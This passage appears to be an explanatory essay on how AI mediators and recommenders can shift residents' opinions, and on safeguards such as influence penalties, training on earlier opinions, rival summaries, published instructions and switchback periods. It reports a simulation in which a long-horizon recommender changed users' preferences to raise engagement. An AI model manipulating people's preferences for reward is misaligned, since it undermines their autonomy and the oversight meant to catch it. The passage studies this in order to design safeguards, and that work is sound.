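| Recommender | Score by current preferences | By initial preferences | By preferences after random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans ahead, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Plans one step, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Plans one step, penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Plans ahead, penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

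The recommender with the highest engagement changed its users' preferences so much that their choices scored slightly below zero when judged by their initial preferences. The penalty reduced its engagement by about 30%. Planning only one step ahead reduced engagement by 24%, but it improved that score only a third as much as the penalty did.

A short horizon removes the reward for changing people now in order to please them later, as the cooperative's ratings showed. It does not prevent influence that is rewarded immediately or happens by accident. In this simulation, the one-step recommender pushed users in the same direction as the long-term planner, but less far. A penalty also covers accidental shifts if the model predicts them. Carroll and colleagues' learned model gave an unpenalised recommender a combined score of 7.17, when its true score was 3.36. The model still ranked the recommenders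 correctly, but an auditor relying on it would have thought the unpenalised one about twice as good as it was.

The researchers designed these simulated users so that manipulation would be rewarded, and they warn that real people have more complicated preferences. Later work has mostly been theoretical. The 2024 comparison of eight alignment targets, by the same lead researcher, showed that even a target based on natural shifts can reward influence. Kanwal and Tran replaced the penalty with a fixed budget. A budget is stricter because a large enough gain in ratings can outweigh a penalty but can't increase the budget. They haven't tested the budget on anyone, and nobody appears to have tried either approach in a real deliberation tool.

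### Training on earlier opinions

A developer could instead train the mediator only on opinions that residents gave before they saw any of its output. The second version would then not be trained on the 40 votes that the first summary added, which breaks the retraining loop. But the second summary could still influence the next vote, and by the second year even residents' "before" opinions would reflect the first year's summary.

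Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2024), in *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems*, simulate what can happen without this precaution. A system warns staff about high-risk cases, and the staff act on the warnings, which cuts bad outcomes from about half of all cases to about 3%. A developer then retrains the system on these improved results, so it underestimates the risk and fails to give needed warnings, and bad outcomes rise again.

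Boeken and colleagues proved that a developer generally can't use data collected while a system was running to work out what would have happened without it. Doing so requires randomised experiments or further assumptions, such as that the developer has measured everything through which the system affects the outcome. For a mediator, that would mean measuring every belief and value the summary might change. A town could far more easily record opinions before switching the mediator on, and keep asking some randomly chosen residents for their views before they read each new summary.

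The drawback is that old opinions go out of date. A mediator trained on what residents thought in 2026 would be a poor guide to what they think in 2036, and discarding their later answers also discards whatever they have learned since. Nobody appears to have compared the two kinds of training in a real deliberation.

### Rival summaries and corrections

A council could publish three summaries instead of one. This reduces the influence of any single framing and helps residents notice what one summary left out. If each had a 60% chance of omitting the bus stop, independently of the others, all three would omit it only 22% of the time. But if the same model wrote all three, the figure could be close to 60%. Using models from different companies might help only a little, since their influence was similar in DeliberationBench.

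Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe an economic model in which two firms offering identical services have no performative power, because users can switch between them. Residents who read whichever summary comes first don't put the same competitive pressure on mediators. Reading three summaries also takes three times as long as reading one, and someone has to choose who writes them.

Fulay and colleagues built something similar into their display of other people's experiences. Before exploring freely, each participant had to look at three people with clearly different positions. The display didn't consistently make people more willing to engage with one another, partly because seeing different views sometimes highlighted divisions.

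The same tool showed each participant where it had placed them on the scale of support and which parts of their interview others would see. A button marked "Disagree with prediction?" let them correct the tool. Fulay and colleagues tested the display as a whole, so their results don't show whether the button or the contrasting profiles reduced the AI's influence.

Corrections work best against misreporting, because each resident is the best judge of whether a summary gets their view right. They work much less well against a summary that is accurate but still persuasive. Members of the Habermas Machine's groups critiqued its statements, and their opinions still shifted towards the majority. Many people also won't bother to send corrections, as the experiment on AI-written opinions showed. If only the most determined residents send them, the summary could reflect their views better than everyone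 else's.

### Published instructions

Publishing a mediator's instructions makes it harder for an operator to slant it secretly. Because X published Grok's instructions, outsiders could trace a slant on abortion to one sentence in them. A dated list of changes would also help in measuring the effect of each change. If a county introduced each change in randomly chosen towns first, every update would also serve as an experiment.

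But instructions don't reveal a slant that comes from training, and they wouldn't have shown how the developer in the flood-plain example picked its summary. The council would also need to know how many versions the developer tried and how it chose between them. Disclosure has a drawback too, because campaigners who know the instructions can tailor their comments to them.

### Periods without the mediator

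A town could switch the mediator off for one month in every four, for example. Residents would then have to read one another's comments, and the council could compare support in months with and without the mediator. Researchers call this a switchback experiment. *Design-Based Weighted Regression Estimators for Average and Conditional Spillover Effects* (2025) notes that such designs suit questions about treating everyone or no one, so contact between neighbours no longer distorts the comparison.

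Withdrawing a mediator to measure its influence can produce too low an estimate, because some of the influence can remain. Suppose the summary raises support from 50% to 64%, and half of the increase remains a month after the council withdraws the summary. Support is then 57%, so the council estimates an effect of 7 points instead of 14. Felton makes a related point about social media. A teenager who quits after two years may keep comparing herself with others, so quitting doesn't show what would have happened if she had never joined. The experiment on X's feed algorithm found a similar lasting effect.

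A break from using the mediator limits dependence on it better than it undoes past influence. A break would be most useful before a town votes on the mediator's rules. The council would also have to do without the mediator's summary, which might be a real loss in a month when it has 3,000 comments to consider.

### How much influence to allow

One objection to all these measures is that people learn from good summaries, and a mediator that never changed anyone's mind would be nearly useless. Kanwal and Tran point out that schools and public health campaigns shape people's preferences on purpose, often for good reasons.

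*Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026) reports a preregistered experiment in which 746 people tried three ways of making AI safety policy. In one, a single AI interviewed them and wrote the policy. In another, AI agents represented them, and in the third they joined the discussion themselves. Their preferences changed in all three, but more when they took part directly than when agents represented them. A council that wanted only to minimise influence would therefore choose the agents and keep its residents out of the discussion.

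A community can restrict a mediator's influence without prohibiting it. Kanwal and Tran suggest that requirements should grow with a system's influence, so a tool that sorts comments about park benches might need no limit. For larger decisions, a county could require a review whenever the mediator may have shifted opinion enough to change the result. Suppose 64% of residents support the flood-plain ban, and a comparison with other towns suggests that the mediator added 10 points, give or take 5. Without the mediator, support could have been as low as 49%, so the county would publish a sample of the original comments, give residents time to read them, and poll again. If the mediator's summary had persuaded people with good reasons, most of them would probably still support the ban.

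Residents could revisit the limit each year, ideally after a month without the mediator. They might tighten it if reviews kept finding slanted summaries, or relax it if people nearly always stood by their new opinions. A limit of 2 points wouldn't be useful, because with only 20 towns to compare, the county would often see a gap that large even if the mediator had no effect.
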